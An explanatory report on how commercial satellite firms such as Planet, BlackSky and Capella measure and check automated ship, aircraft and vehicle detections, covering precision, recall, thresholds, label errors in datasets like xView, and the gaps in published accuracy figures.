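# Human quality assurance of automated detections at commercial satellite analytics firms

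## How satellite companies turn images into lists of detected objects

Several companies photograph the Earth from orbit, or buy images from firms that do, and sell lists of the objects that software finds in the images, such as ships, aircraft, vehicles, and new roads and buildings. Each entry is a detection, a report by the software that a certain kind of object is at a certain place in an image. The software sometimes mistakes whitecaps or scraps of cloud for ships, and it misses some real ships. People at the company or its customers catch some of these errors, but the companies publish little about who checks the detections, how many they check, and what they find.

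Human review of automated detections also matters outside the commercial industry because armed forces and intelligence agencies run similar software over their own imagery. Their analysts also accept or reject the software's detections, and their error rates are mostly unpublished. Outsiders who want to judge that work may rely on evidence from commercial firms, which sell to some of the same agencies and publish a few figures, or on open datasets such as xView, a public set of satellite images in which people have marked the objects. The two questions are how far human review changes the errors that reach a commercial customer, and whether commercial figures and open datasets can stand in for the military error rates that outsiders cannot see.

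### The firms

BlackSky, a publicly traded Virginia company founded in 2014, designs, builds and operates its own satellites. The newest series, Gen-3, takes images with a resolution of 35 centimetres, according to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). BlackSky photographs selected places, some up to 15 times a day, and its software platform, Spectra, finds and counts objects in the images. BlackSky (2025) announced the first automated detections from a Gen-3 satellite three weeks after launch, including boats and vehicles on the Cape Town waterfront and aircraft at Wellington airport. BlackSky's models now detect over 35 types of object, according to its *Gen-3* product page.

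Planet takes less detailed images but photographs most places about once a day. Its Doves, satellites measuring 10 by 10 by 30 centimetres, cover almost all the world's land at roughly 3 metres per pixel, according to its guide to the fleet. The company is also adding sharper satellites, the 30-centimetre-class Pelicans, and opened a factory in Berlin in September to build them (Planet, 2026). The ship and aircraft detections it sells as standard products come from Dove images.

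Orbital Insight, founded in Palo Alto in 2013, had no satellites of its own. It ran its software on other companies' images and combined the results with data such as mobile phone locations. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it counted cars on Beijing's 4th Ring Road in Airbus satellite images and found 500 on 1 March 2020 and 1,131 on 20 April, as the journalist Debra Werner reported in the trade publication SpaceNews. These counts do not show how many cars the software missed or falsely detected. In May 2024, Orbital Insight was bought by Privateer, a Hawaiian company that had until then concentrated on objects in orbit. Privateer planned to combine Orbital Insight's analysis platform, TerraScope, with its own software, according to Via Satellite's *Steve Wozniak's Privateer Acquires Orbital Insight*.

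Two other firms, Maxar Intelligence (now Vantor) and Ursa Space Systems, serve as comparisons. Maxar owns high-resolution satellites and also sells detections. In June 2025, according to Maxar's *Press releases*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that buys and produces intelligence from imagery, ordered automated detection of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars. Ursa analyses radar images from other operators' satellites. Unlike ordinary cameras, radar works at night and through cloud.

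### From the camera to the customer

Planet documents its ship detection in more detail than most firms, so this example uses one of its images. A Dove satellite photographs a shipping lane and sends down a raw frame. Planet's software first subtracts the sensor's own noise, evens out differences in sensitivity across the chip and converts the pixel values into physical units of light. It then orthorectifies the frame by matching points in it with points in older reference images, placing it on the map and removing the distortions that hills and valleys cause. For what Planet calls a visual image, the software also corrects for the height of the sun, sharpens the edges and adjusts the colours to suit the human eye. The sample record in Planet's *Technical Specification* for vessels suggests that the ship detector runs on this visual version.

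This preparation is harder at sea. Open water has few fixed points to match and cloud hides some of them, so a ship's first reported position may be provisional. A field in the delivered record marks whether the position can still change. Heavy cloud can also leave a day with no usable image, so a day without detections is weak evidence that the sea was empty. Planet (2019) warned customers in an early list of frequently asked questions that such a day might mean cloud, a missing image or nothing to find.

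Next comes the model, a neural network that learned from thousands of images in which people had marked the ships. Planet splits the work into two steps:

1. Segmentation. The model goes through the image pixel by pixel and produces a probability mask, a second picture of the same scene in which each pixel's value is the estimated chance that it belongs to a vessel. Open water comes out close to 0 and a clearly visible hull close to 1.
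2. Boxes. Software turns each likely patch of the mask into an oriented box, one that lies along the ship instead of square to the map. The box gives estimates of the ship's length, width and heading.

Planet describes the method as highly effective for vessels longer than 25 metres. Customers who pay for the enhanced version also get a predicted class for each ship, such as tanker, cargo or military, and a flag on ships that appear to be transferring goods to one another at sea.

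The model gives every box a confidence score, a numerical estimate of how likely the detection is to be correct. Readers can safely treat the 0.718 in Planet's sample record as a 72 per cent chance that the ship is real only if somebody has compared the scores with labelled images and found that about 72 in every 100 detections with that score are correct. Planet reports no such comparison in the specification.

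Software uses the score to filter detections, discarding those below a threshold, and some of this seems to happen before the customer sees anything. The vessel specification describes a scale from 0 to 1, but Planet tells customers on a support page that the scores they receive run from 0.3 to 1. In 2019 the range began at 0.25. For new roads and buildings it begins at 0.5, according to Planet's *Querying Results*, a guide for programmers. The most likely explanation is that Planet discards all detections below a minimum score it sets, though it does not say so explicitly.

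A person may then check the detections. Planet's specification mentions no such step for vessels. BlackSky tells investors that its constellation can deliver imagery and analytics "without requiring a human in the loop", though people may still check some of the output. It presents automation to buyers as a way to free analysts for interpretation, but neither statement describes how the company controls quality.

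What finally arrives is a text file with one entry for each box. Planet's sample entry describes a vessel 26.83 metres long and 7.61 metres wide, on a heading of 213 degrees, in an image from 6 September 2026 with 21 per cent cloud cover. Some of the small print bears directly on checking:

- The standard vessel product contains no imagery. Customers who want to see for themselves whether a box holds a ship need access to the images from elsewhere, or a dearer version.
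- On 2 October 2026 Planet removed the field for the model's version from its vessel records, along with the fields for image quality and sun angle. Planet's *Technical Specification* for aircraft still includes all of these. Without a version number in each record, it is harder to tell whether a change in the number of ships comes from the sea or from a software update.
- Two satellites may photograph the same harbour on the same morning, and one ship then appears twice. In 2019 Planet's statistics service dealt with this by merging detections within 10 metres and 20 minutes of each other.

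### Counting the errors

Suppose an image contains 20 ships and the software returns 18 detections. Sixteen of them fall on real ships. The other two are false alarms, detections where there is no ship. The four ships the software didn't detect are misses.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 16 out of 18, or 0.89. Recall is the share of real objects that the software detects, here 16 out of 20, or 0.80. A customer who acts on a detection cares about precision, since it gives the odds that the trip is worth making. One who needs to know about every ship in the area cares about recall. The F1 score folds both into one number:

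F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the 20 ships, F1 is 0.84. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high score by doing well on only one. The score does not show which of the two is low.

Planet publishes a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.84 for ships over 25 metres in open water, which means it missed about one in six of these ships in its own test. Planet promises navies, coast guards and others in its *Vessel Detection* overview that "if it is on the surface, we can see it," which is hard to reconcile with that recall.

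None of these measures counts the empty water that the software correctly left unmarked, because there is no natural way to count it. Precision therefore depends on how many ships are in the scene. If the same detector searches an equally large stretch of sea with only one ship in it, finds that ship, and again produces two false alarms, its precision falls from 0.89 to 0.33, although the software has not changed.

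Testers need a rule for deciding when a detection "falls on" a ship. They compare the software's box with one drawn by a person, which they treat as correct and call ground truth. The usual rule relies on the overlap score, or IoU (for "intersection over union"), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. Testers often require a score of at least 0.5 to count a detection as correct.

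Under this rule, the same position error lowers the score more for a small object than for a large one. The vessel in Planet's sample record measures 26.83 by 7.61 metres. If the software draws a box of the right size but places it 3 metres, or one pixel, too far to the side, its box and the correct one share a strip 4.61 metres wide and together cover one 10.61 metres wide, so the overlap score is 0.43. At a cut-off of 0.5, the tester must record a false alarm and a miss, even though the software has found the ship. For a ship 30 metres wide, the same error would give a score of 0.82.

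The number of pixels an object fills depends on the ground sample distance, which is the width of ground covered by one pixel. Planet (2021) gives this as 3.7 to 4.1 metres for a Dove looking straight down, while the sample vessel record lists 3.0. At 3 metres, the sample vessel is about nine pixels long and two or three wide. At BlackSky's 35 centimetres, it would be about 77 pixels long and 22 wide. A 4.5-metre car is one and a half pixels long at 3 metres and about 13 at 35 centimetres, which largely explains why BlackSky sells vehicle detections and Planet's Dove products cover only ships, aircraft, roads and buildings.

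### Raising the threshold

A detector's precision and recall change with the threshold. The invented figures below show the usual pattern for the 20 ships.

| Threshold | Detections | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

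Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 removes all four false alarms but also removes six real ships. *Analytic Feeds Viewer*, Planet's guide to the web tool in which customers can set their own threshold, states that a higher setting reduces false alarms but may exclude some real objects with low scores. The best setting depends on the job, as Planet told customers in 2019. A coast guard with a single patrol aircraft may prefer 0.8, because every false alarm wastes a flight. An analyst searching for one particular ship would rather look through 22 boxes than risk missing it. F1 is highest at the lowest threshold in this example, but only because it weights precision and recall equally, which few customers do.

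The trade-off gets worse as the objects get smaller. Vargas Poulsen (2026), in *Ask Global Fishing Watch*, describes how Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation that tracks fishing fleets, searches Planet's images for boats 5 to 10 metres long. Each boat is only a few pixels and is easy to confuse with sun glint, whitecaps or another vessel's wake, so the first pass produces a noisy set of detections. If real boats and whitecaps receive similar scores, no threshold will separate them. Other filters, such as one that removes detections from cloudy parts of an image, have the same problem. According to the notes to Global Fishing Watch's *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections*, a dataset from European satellites with coarser images, its filters probably remove some real vessels and let some noise through.

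Customers can raise the threshold but cannot lower it below the company's minimum. If a feed starts at 0.3, a ship that scored 0.28 will not be in the file, and a person who checks only the delivered boxes will miss it.

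## Ground truth: the human labels against which detections are judged

Published precision and recall figures measure how closely software agrees with labels, and people make nearly all of those labels. Labellers overlook ships, draw boxes in the wrong place and mistake shadows for cars, and testers count these errors against the software. A tester records a false alarm when the software finds a ship that the labeller overlooked, and a miss when the software correctly ignores a patch of foam that the labeller drew a box around.

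Commercial firms rarely explain how they check their labels, but the makers of xView explained their checks and stated how much error they would accept.

### The labelling of xView

Staff of the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, built xView with NGA and the satellite company DigitalGlobe. The dataset holds about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, spread over more than 1,400 square kilometres of 30-centimetre images. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) report in *xView* that all the labellers worked at one site, to keep the labels consistent. In training sessions they saw correct and incorrect labels for every class, and they could message the dataset team with questions, such as how to tell a facility from a building.

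Each labeller took one general category, such as trucks, and worked through one chip at a time, a chip being a square of ground one kilometre on a side. The main instructions were:

- Draw a tight box around every object, with its sides parallel to the edges of the image.
- Leave an object out only if less than about 20 per cent of it is visible.
- In a cluster, label each object separately.
- Give the specific class, such as pickup truck, only when confident. Otherwise fall back to the general class, truck.

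The labellers did not always manage the third of these, and some groups of closely spaced buildings ended up inside a single box. The rule on parallel sides also means that the box around a ship lying diagonally contains a lot of water. Planet's sample vessel from the previous section would fill only 37 per cent of such a box. If a tester compared a perfect oriented box with an xView-style label, the overlap score would be 0.37 and the detection would fail at a cut-off of 0.5. Testers therefore have to convert both boxes to the same format before comparing them.

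Three rounds of checking followed. Labellers took turns reviewing one another's work for wrong classes, badly fitting boxes and duplicates. Supervisors then looked for more mechanical faults, such as boxes outside the chip, empty tiles and unfinished chips, and used what they found in further training sessions.

The last round was an audit, a check of a sample to estimate the error rate. For each batch of labels, co-authors of the paper and professional imagery analysts labelled six chips themselves as a gold standard. A worker's label matched an expert's if their overlap score was at least 0.5, and the batch passed if the workers' labels reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95. The team returned failed batches for correction and sent difficult chips to Tomnod, a separate crowdsourcing platform.

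Six chips are enough to judge the common classes but far too few to judge the rare ones. At xView's average density, they would hold about 4,300 objects, most of them buildings and small cars. Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018), in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, found only 149 training examples of trucks carrying liquid, or about one for every six average chips, so a batch could pass with nearly all of these trucks mislabelled.

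### A batch that only just passes

If a batch is exactly at the pass mark and covers an area with 100 real objects, the workers labelled 95 of them and missed 5, a recall of 0.95. At a precision of 0.75, those 95 correct labels are three quarters of the total, so there are about 127 labels, of which about 32 are spurious.

A perfect detector run on the same area would return exactly 100 boxes, one for each real object. Ninety-five would match a label. The other five would fall on unlabelled objects and count as false alarms, so the measured precision would be 0.95. The detector would return no boxes for the 32 spurious labels, which would count as misses, so the measured recall would be 95 out of 127, or 0.75. The detector's measured precision therefore equals the labels' recall, and its measured recall equals the labels' precision.

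The second row below does the same for an ordinary detector that finds 80 of the 100 objects and adds 10 false alarms. It assumes the unlabelled objects are spread evenly across those the detector finds and those it misses, and that none of its false alarms matches a spurious label.

| Detector | True precision | True recall | Detections that match a label | Measured precision | Measured recall |
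|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.80 | 76 of 90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

At most five of the 32 spurious labels could be boxes drawn in slightly the wrong place, because a misplaced box also leaves its object unlabelled, and only five objects are unlabelled. At least 27 would have to be something else, such as duplicates, boxes around nothing, or objects that the experts chose not to label.

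These are consequences of the pass mark, not measurements of xView. Lam and colleagues do not publish the batches' actual scores, which may all have been well above the minimum.

Shermeyer and Van Etten of CosmiQ Works, a laboratory of the US intelligence community's investment firm In-Q-Tel, nevertheless wrote that many objects in the dataset "are mislabeled or simply missed by labelers", and that this raised the false alarm rates they measured. They show one scene with unlabelled cars and another with plainly wrong boat labels. Partly because of these errors, they merged the vehicle, aircraft and boat classes into five broad groups before testing.

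*Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) lists inconsistencies between classes, such as vessels without the label "maritime vessel" and car parks that labellers marked as vehicle lots in some cases but not others. The fallback rule probably adds to these inconsistencies. If one labeller is sure that a ship is a ferry and another is unsure about an identical ship, the two ships get different labels, and a detector that calls both ferries is marked wrong on one. According to DSIAC, a US defence information centre, the makers accepted in their own paper that their method of collecting labels left some noise in them.

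Label errors can also make software look better than it is. In the ordinary detector's case, suppose there are no spurious labels and the five unlabelled objects are all small and dim, so the software missed them too. The tester then counts 80 detections among the 95 labelled objects and reports a recall of 0.84, when the true figure is 0.80. This is realistic because objects that are hard for people to detect are often hard for software too. Developers measure their models on a hold-out set of labelled images kept out of training, but this does not prevent the problem if the same labellers, with the same habits, labelled both the training and hold-out sets.

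### Labels from something other than the image

One remedy is to give the labeller better evidence than the software gets. Planet does this for aircraft. Its software searches Dove images, but its labellers mark the aircraft in an image from a SkySat, one of the company's sharper satellites, taken within three minutes of the Dove image. Planet then transfers the labels to the Dove image. The company trained its aircraft model on more than 15,000 labels made this way, from hundreds of airfields and all seasons.

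Using SkySat labels makes recall a stricter measure, because aircraft too faint for either a person or the software to find in the Dove image, at 3.7 metres per pixel, still count as misses. If someone labelled the Dove image directly, those aircraft would be left out of the count. Planet reports a recall of 0.78 for aircraft at least 20 metres in length or wingspan. The specification doesn't make clear whether Planet labelled its test images in the same way as its training images. If it did, this is a stricter result than 0.78 against labels drawn on the Dove image.

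Nearmap, an Australian company that photographs towns and cities from aircraft, gives its labellers images from several dates and angles, plus 3D models, rather than a sharper image, to decide whether an object is there. When the software misses a swimming pool hidden by leaves, Nearmap counts an error if the labeller can see the pool in an earlier or later survey. It also draws a significant part of its test sample from cases where its models' predictions are least certain, so its scores probably understate how well the software does on ordinary houses and pools.

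Many ships broadcast their position by radio, which provides a third kind of evidence. In *xView3-SAR*, Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) used these broadcasts to label radar images. They matched the positions each ship reported before and after an image was taken to the bright spots an algorithm had detected in it. A broadcast is more reliable evidence of a ship than a few bright pixels, but vessels fishing illegally often switch off their signal. Trained labellers therefore also inspected 437 of the 991 images by eye and recorded their confidence in each label. The team acknowledged that this made the labels partly subjective, since a rock, a platform and a ship can look alike in radar images of this resolution.

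### Two hard cases

Neither Planet's method nor Nearmap's works for a moving aircraft. Planet limits its product to aircraft at rest, but an aircraft standing still in the SkySat image may have started to taxi by the time of the Dove image. The aircraft in Planet's sample record is 38.55 metres long. Once it has rolled forward more than a third of its length, about 13 metres, the overlap score between its old and new boxes is below 0.5. It would cover that distance in three minutes at an average speed of about 7 centimetres per second. The transferred label then marks where the aircraft was, and a detector that correctly finds the aircraft is scored with both a false alarm and a miss.

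Labellers could compare the two images and discard any aircraft that had moved, but Planet does not say whether they do, and they would then be relying on the coarse image again. Nearmap's images from other dates would not help with aircraft, because that method depends on the object staying in place, as a swimming pool does.

*Artificial Intelligence for Analysts in the Age of Rapid Revisit* (Estrada, Governski and Betz, 2020), a post on Maxar's blog, describes an attempt to count the new cars parked outside the Hyundai plant in Ulsan, South Korea, in a single 30-centimetre image. Five trained data scientists counted 880, 883, 953, 1,013 and 1,049. Two of the authors counted 1,117 and 1,129, and one author's mother and niece counted 1,041 and 1,182. Maxar's software returned 1,267. Some people mistook shadows for cars, and others skipped cars they did not recognise as cars. They could not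 agree whether one corner of the car park held five cars or six, because a shadow lay across what was either a sixth car or an empty space.

This exercise was informal, but it gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. The same software output has a precision of at most 0.69 if the count of 880 is the ground truth, and at most 0.93 if the count of 1,182 is. Precision would reach either limit only if the software had found every car in that count.

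A sharper image might settle whether there are five cars or six, but commercial satellites offered nothing sharper than 30 centimetres at the time, so there was no better image to transfer labels from. An image from another day would show the cars present on that day instead. An image taken at the same moment from a different angle might reveal the gap between the cars, if one existed. Without one, the label for the sixth car should record that people disagree about it, which a yes-or-no box cannot do.

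### What relabelling has found

Several research groups have recently rechecked well-known datasets to count the errors in their labels. The largest of these studies, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covered two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC, and two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every object they could find, over three passes, and then drew boxes. At least 11 people judged what each box contained, and the label includes the share who chose each class, so a figure in a doorway can be labelled a pedestrian with a probability of 0.6.

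The last two columns of the table give the missing labels as a percentage of the original labels. The stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class had a probability of at least 0.8.

| Dataset | Original labels | After relabelling | Increase | Missing labels | Missing labels, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% | 44.1% | 7.3% |
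| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 8.4% | 3.6% |

Missing labels were by far the most common error, and wrong classes were the least common. Some of KITTI's omissions were deliberate, because its makers had marked certain regions to be ignored. Experts who reviewed a sample of KITTI images found that the original labels lacked 41.5 per cent of the visible objects and that 11.6 per cent were still unlabelled after relabelling.

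The drop in the last column matters for satellite work, where many objects, such as cars in BlackSky's images and small ships in Planet's, are much smaller than 40 pixels. If labellers overlook small objects in satellite images as often as in street scenes, most of the missing labels will be among the ships and vehicles that customers pay to find. The comparison is loose, though, because a small car in a street photograph is usually far away and half hidden by other cars, while satellites photograph cars from above.

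In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), researchers corrected the labels on 97 KITTI images, keeping 525 of the 566 original boxes, removing 41 and adding 430. Nearly all the added boxes were around cars that the original labellers had left out. Measured against the corrected set, the original labels had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.55, so they would have easily passed xView's test for precision but fallen far short on recall.

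These errors change detectors' scores, sometimes drastically. Penquitt and colleagues used average precision, which combines precision at different levels of recall into one score out of 100. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a written description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Most likely, RT-DETR had learned to leave out the same objects as KITTI's labellers, which raised its score on the old test. The researchers conclude that relabelling leaves the ranking of detectors largely unchanged, but on KITTI these two swapped places. A satellite company that trains and tests its models on labels from one team could be misled in the same way, and testing on its hold-out set would not reveal the problem.

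Software can help find label errors, but so far it misses many. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, examined only KITTI's pedestrian labels and found that at least 18 per cent were missing or inaccurate. Even the best automatic methods overlooked up to 66 per cent of these errors. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a model on errors they had planted. They reviewed the suggestions of this model and an older method and confirmed 459 real errors in the Cityscapes validation set, but did not claim to have found them all.

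Careful human relabelling works better but is slow. In the pedestrian study, people spent an average of 104 seconds producing each box and another 125 seconds judging what it contained. At that rate, xView's million objects would take about 63,000 hours, or more than 30 years of work for one person.

Confirming a suggested label is quicker than choosing one from scratch, but it introduces its own bias. In the 2026 relabelling, annotators saw a proposed class for each box. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposed class received a probability almost 17 percentage points higher than when other annotators judged the same objects without a suggestion. KITTI's street scenes showed no such effect. People seem to rely on the suggestion when the image is ambiguous, as it often is when an object is only a few pixels across.

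None of these recounts includes satellite images. Two studies examine label errors in overhead images, but neither counts the mistakes people make when they draw boxes. In *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing*, Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) added artificial errors to building outlines that they assumed to be nearly clean. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of real labels for the same pixels in six datasets, covering land cover, cloud, floods and surface water. The median overlap score was 0.62, but one label in each pair came from an existing map product or an algorithm, so the score doesn't measure how often human labellers make mistakes.

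Direct evidence on the quality of bounding-box labels in overhead images is mostly anecdotal. *GeoScope* (2026) reports that among 16 random crops from each of two datasets, FAIR1M and DIOR, a few contained visible but unlabelled objects. Hong, Li and Chanussot (2026), in *VesselBench-800K*, reused about 22,000 images from DOTA, a collection of satellite and aerial pictures. They had to relabel the ships by hand, partly because small or tightly packed vessels had not been labelled, but they do not say how many.

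In the first version of DOTA, the labellers left out objects smaller than 10 pixels, according to *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021). The next version kept the same images but added the small objects and one new class, and the number of labels rose from 188,282 to 403,318, figures that *FGAA-FPN* (2026) repeats. The labellers omitted the small objects deliberately, but this affects a detector's score in the same way as omitting them by mistake. A detector that found every object labelled in the second version, and nothing else, would have a precision of 0.47 against the first version's labels.

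## Published accuracy figures and what they leave out

Planet scores its detectors against labeled data and publishes the results, while BlackSky and Orbital Insight describe how good their detectors are without giving error rates. The figures below come from Planet and measure the software's output before any customer checks it.

| What the software looks for | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
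| Ships | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Ships over 25 metres in open water, in a hold-out set of 20 per cent of Planet's labelled images |
| Aircraft | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Aircraft of at least 20 metres, in a test set from around the world |
| Roads | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Hold-out set of 20 per cent |
| Buildings | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Hold-out set of 20 per cent |
| New roads and buildings | 0.94 | None | None | Hundreds of detections, which people checked |

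Planet measures accuracy for ships and aircraft by counting objects. For roads and buildings, its software classifies every pixel as road, building or background, and the accuracy scores appear to be based on pixel counts. If so, a road that the software finds but draws one pixel too far to the side lowers both precision and recall.

### Small ships, ports and cloud

Planet's test counts only ships over 25 metres long, which leaves out many fishing boats, patrol craft and yachts. Global Fishing Watch's *Partnering with Planet to bring coastal waters and small vessels into focus* includes a Planet image of the Florida Keys during a two-day lobster season. It shows more than 40 boats that are too small to detect in the organisation's other imagery. Missing those boats would not lower the recall Planet publishes for its own software.

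The test also combines results for ships of very different sizes. According to Planet's *Vessel Detection Size Guidelines*, accuracy varies for ships of 10 to 30 metres and is more reliable above 50 metres, so 0.84 is probably an average of lower recall for shorter ships and higher recall for longer ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the software finds 90 per cent of ships over 50 metres and 70 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres. If 70 per cent of the ships in the test are over 50 metres, the overall recall is 0.84. In a fishing ground where only 20 per cent are over 50 metres, the same software has a recall of 0.74.

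The test also leaves out ports, although Planet (2019) told customers that the ship detector was only for ports and shorelines, where the water is calmer and ships generally stay put, and that open water would need different training data. The current figures cover only open water, and Planet's support page *Vessels missed by Vessel Detection that look like detected ones* confirms that they do not apply to other conditions. Customers who watch a harbour therefore have no published figure for it, and the open-water figure is a poor substitute because ships in harbour often lie side by side or against a quay. Airbus, which sells detections from its own satellites, warned customers in 2022 that its ship detector was not suited to ships packed closely in a harbour or marina.

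Cloud reduces the share of ships reported to the customer without reducing the published recall. Labellers cannot mark a ship hidden by thick cloud, so it does not count as a miss. Planet's sample record comes from an image with 21 per cent cloud cover. If the cloud hides 21 per cent of the ships and the software finds 84 per cent of the rest, the customer learns of 66 per cent of the ships present.

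Planet also doesn't report the threshold it used in the test or how closely a detection had to match a label to count as correct, both of which affect the scores. If it tested at 0.5, for example, but delivers every detection above 0.3, its customers receive more false alarms and miss fewer ships than the figures suggest. The matching rule matters most for ships near the 25-metre limit, such as the one in Planet's sample record.

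### One figure for all aircraft

When Planet introduced its aircraft detection product, Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.82 for aircraft of at least 25 metres in *Aircraft Detection at Planetary Scale*. After many experiments, they had decided that smaller aircraft were too small to detect reliably in Dove images. Planet now gives the same score for aircraft of at least 20 metres. A better model could have kept the score unchanged on this harder test, but Planet does not say whether the model improved.

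The change matters especially for military aircraft. A Su-27 fighter, about 22 metres long, is below the old limit and above the new one. An F-16, at about 15 metres, is below both, so Planet's figures don't measure how often the software finds one.

Van Etten and Shermeyer, who had earlier reported the label errors in xView, also describe how Planet handles aircraft that taxi between the SkySat image and the Dove image, which the specification leaves out. About 2 per cent of aircraft moved, and the team removed their labels during quality control. This keeps bad labels out of the training data. If the team did the same with its test images, however, correctly detecting one of these aircraft in its new position would count as a false alarm, which would lower measured precision slightly.

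In one of their examples, the software repeatedly failed to report what looked like an aircraft in Dove images of an airfield. A sharper SkySat image showed that the aircraft was painted on the tarmac, so the software had correctly left it out. A reviewer with only the Dove images would have recorded a missed detection each time.

About half of the labels were of military aircraft and half of civilian ones, but Planet publishes a single set of scores for both. Capella Space, an American company with radar satellites, shows how much such a figure can hide. It publishes separate results for six kinds of aircraft:

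| Class | Precision | Recall | F1, all aircraft pooled | F1, averaged by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian aeroplane | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Helicopter | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Fighter | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Bomber | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Medium transport or special mission | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Heavy transport | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

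The software misses nearly half of the medium transports but only about one in six of the heavy ones. A customer who knew only the average recall of 0.71 would expect it to miss about three in ten aircraft of any kind.

The last column is more useful to a customer interested in a particular airfield, because averaging by image gives each image equal weight, while pooling gives an airfield with 60 fighters far more weight than one with two. For fighters the score falls from 0.75 to 0.54, most likely because the software does worse on images with few of them. Capella also gives margins of error, which are as wide as 0.06 either way for bombers, and states its overlap cut-off of 0.25. The usual cut-off is 0.5, and the scores would be lower if Capella had used it. Radar images differ too much from Planet's for these numbers to apply to Planet's aircraft detections, but Planet could publish the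 same breakdown.

### Precision in emptier water

Even in open water, precision falls when there are fewer ships to find, and Planet's figures allow a rough estimate of how far. In a stretch with 1,000 ships over 25 metres, a detector that performed exactly as it did in the test, with a recall of 0.84, would find 840 ships and miss 160. At a precision of 0.89, those 840 ships would make up 89 per cent of about 944 detections, and the other 104 would be false alarms.

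Now take the same water on a day with fewer ships. The waves and scraps of cloud that fooled the software are still there, so assume that it still produces 104 false alarms. Precision is then:

Precision = (recall × ships) ÷ (recall × ships + false alarms)

| Ships present | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 104 | 0.89 |
| 300 | 252 | 48 | 104 | 0.71 |
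| 100 | 84 | 16 | 104 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 104 | 0.07 |

With fewer than about 124 ships, most detections are false. Recall is 0.84 in every row. A coast guard that sent a boat to every detection would waste about one trip in nine in the busy water and more than half its trips when there are 100 ships.

In real seas, rough weather produces more false alarms than a flat calm. According to Planet's *False Positive Vessel Detection Results*, waves, islands, cloud and image faults cause most false alarms, which generally have lower scores. A customer can therefore remove some by raising the threshold.

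To apply the formula to their own waters, customers would need to know how many ships Planet's test images contained, or how many false alarms the software produced per thousand square kilometres. Planet publishes neither figure. People who assemble images for labelling have good reason to choose ones that contain ships, since labellers learn little from empty sea. If Planet did so, its precision of 0.89 overstates what customers can expect in marine reserves, along remote borders and in other places where ships are rare.

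### What a confidence score promises

Customers can't fully get around this problem by using the score on each detection, which Planet describes as an indication of how likely the detection is to be a true positive. Detections with higher scores should be more likely to be correct, but the score is not a probability without a comparison against labelled images.

The scores Planet gives its detections of new roads and buildings are not probabilities that the detections are real. The software predicts each pixel's value from past images, then measures how many standard deviations the actual value is from the prediction. Planet found that departures of more than 10.5 standard deviations were very likely to be real construction and smaller ones were mostly false alarms, so it discards the latter. It converts the rest into scores between 0.5 and 1, and most detections score between 0.5 and 0.75.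 If these scores were probabilities, between a quarter and a half of those detections would be false, but when people checked hundreds of detections from more than 100 regions, they found that only about 6 per cent were false.

The scores for new construction are therefore too low to read as probabilities. Customers would have to check a sample themselves to find out whether Planet's ship scores are too low, too high or about right.

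Even a score that was accurate in the test would be too high in water with fewer ships. Suppose 100 detections in the busy water have a score of 0.7, and 70 of them are real ships. In water with a tenth of the ships and the same waves, the software would produce about 7 real detections with that score and 30 false ones, so each would have about a 19 per cent chance of being a ship.

Each detection in Planet's enhanced ship product comes with several scores, which are easy to misread. The sample record gives a confidence of 0.996 that the vessel is a tanker, but only 0.718 that the object is a vessel at all. A customer who saw only the label "Tanker" and the 0.996 might feel nearly certain that the object was a tanker. Planet publishes no precision or recall for its ship classes, including "Military", or for its flags on ships that appear to be transferring goods.

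Capella Space's own ship product lists separately the values that Planet combines. Each record contains the model's original confidence, a probability that the detection is real, and a final value adjusted for the object's size and distribution. Customers can at least see which number Capella intends as a probability, but they would still need labelled images from their own area to check whether it is accurate there.

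### Claims of accuracy without error rates

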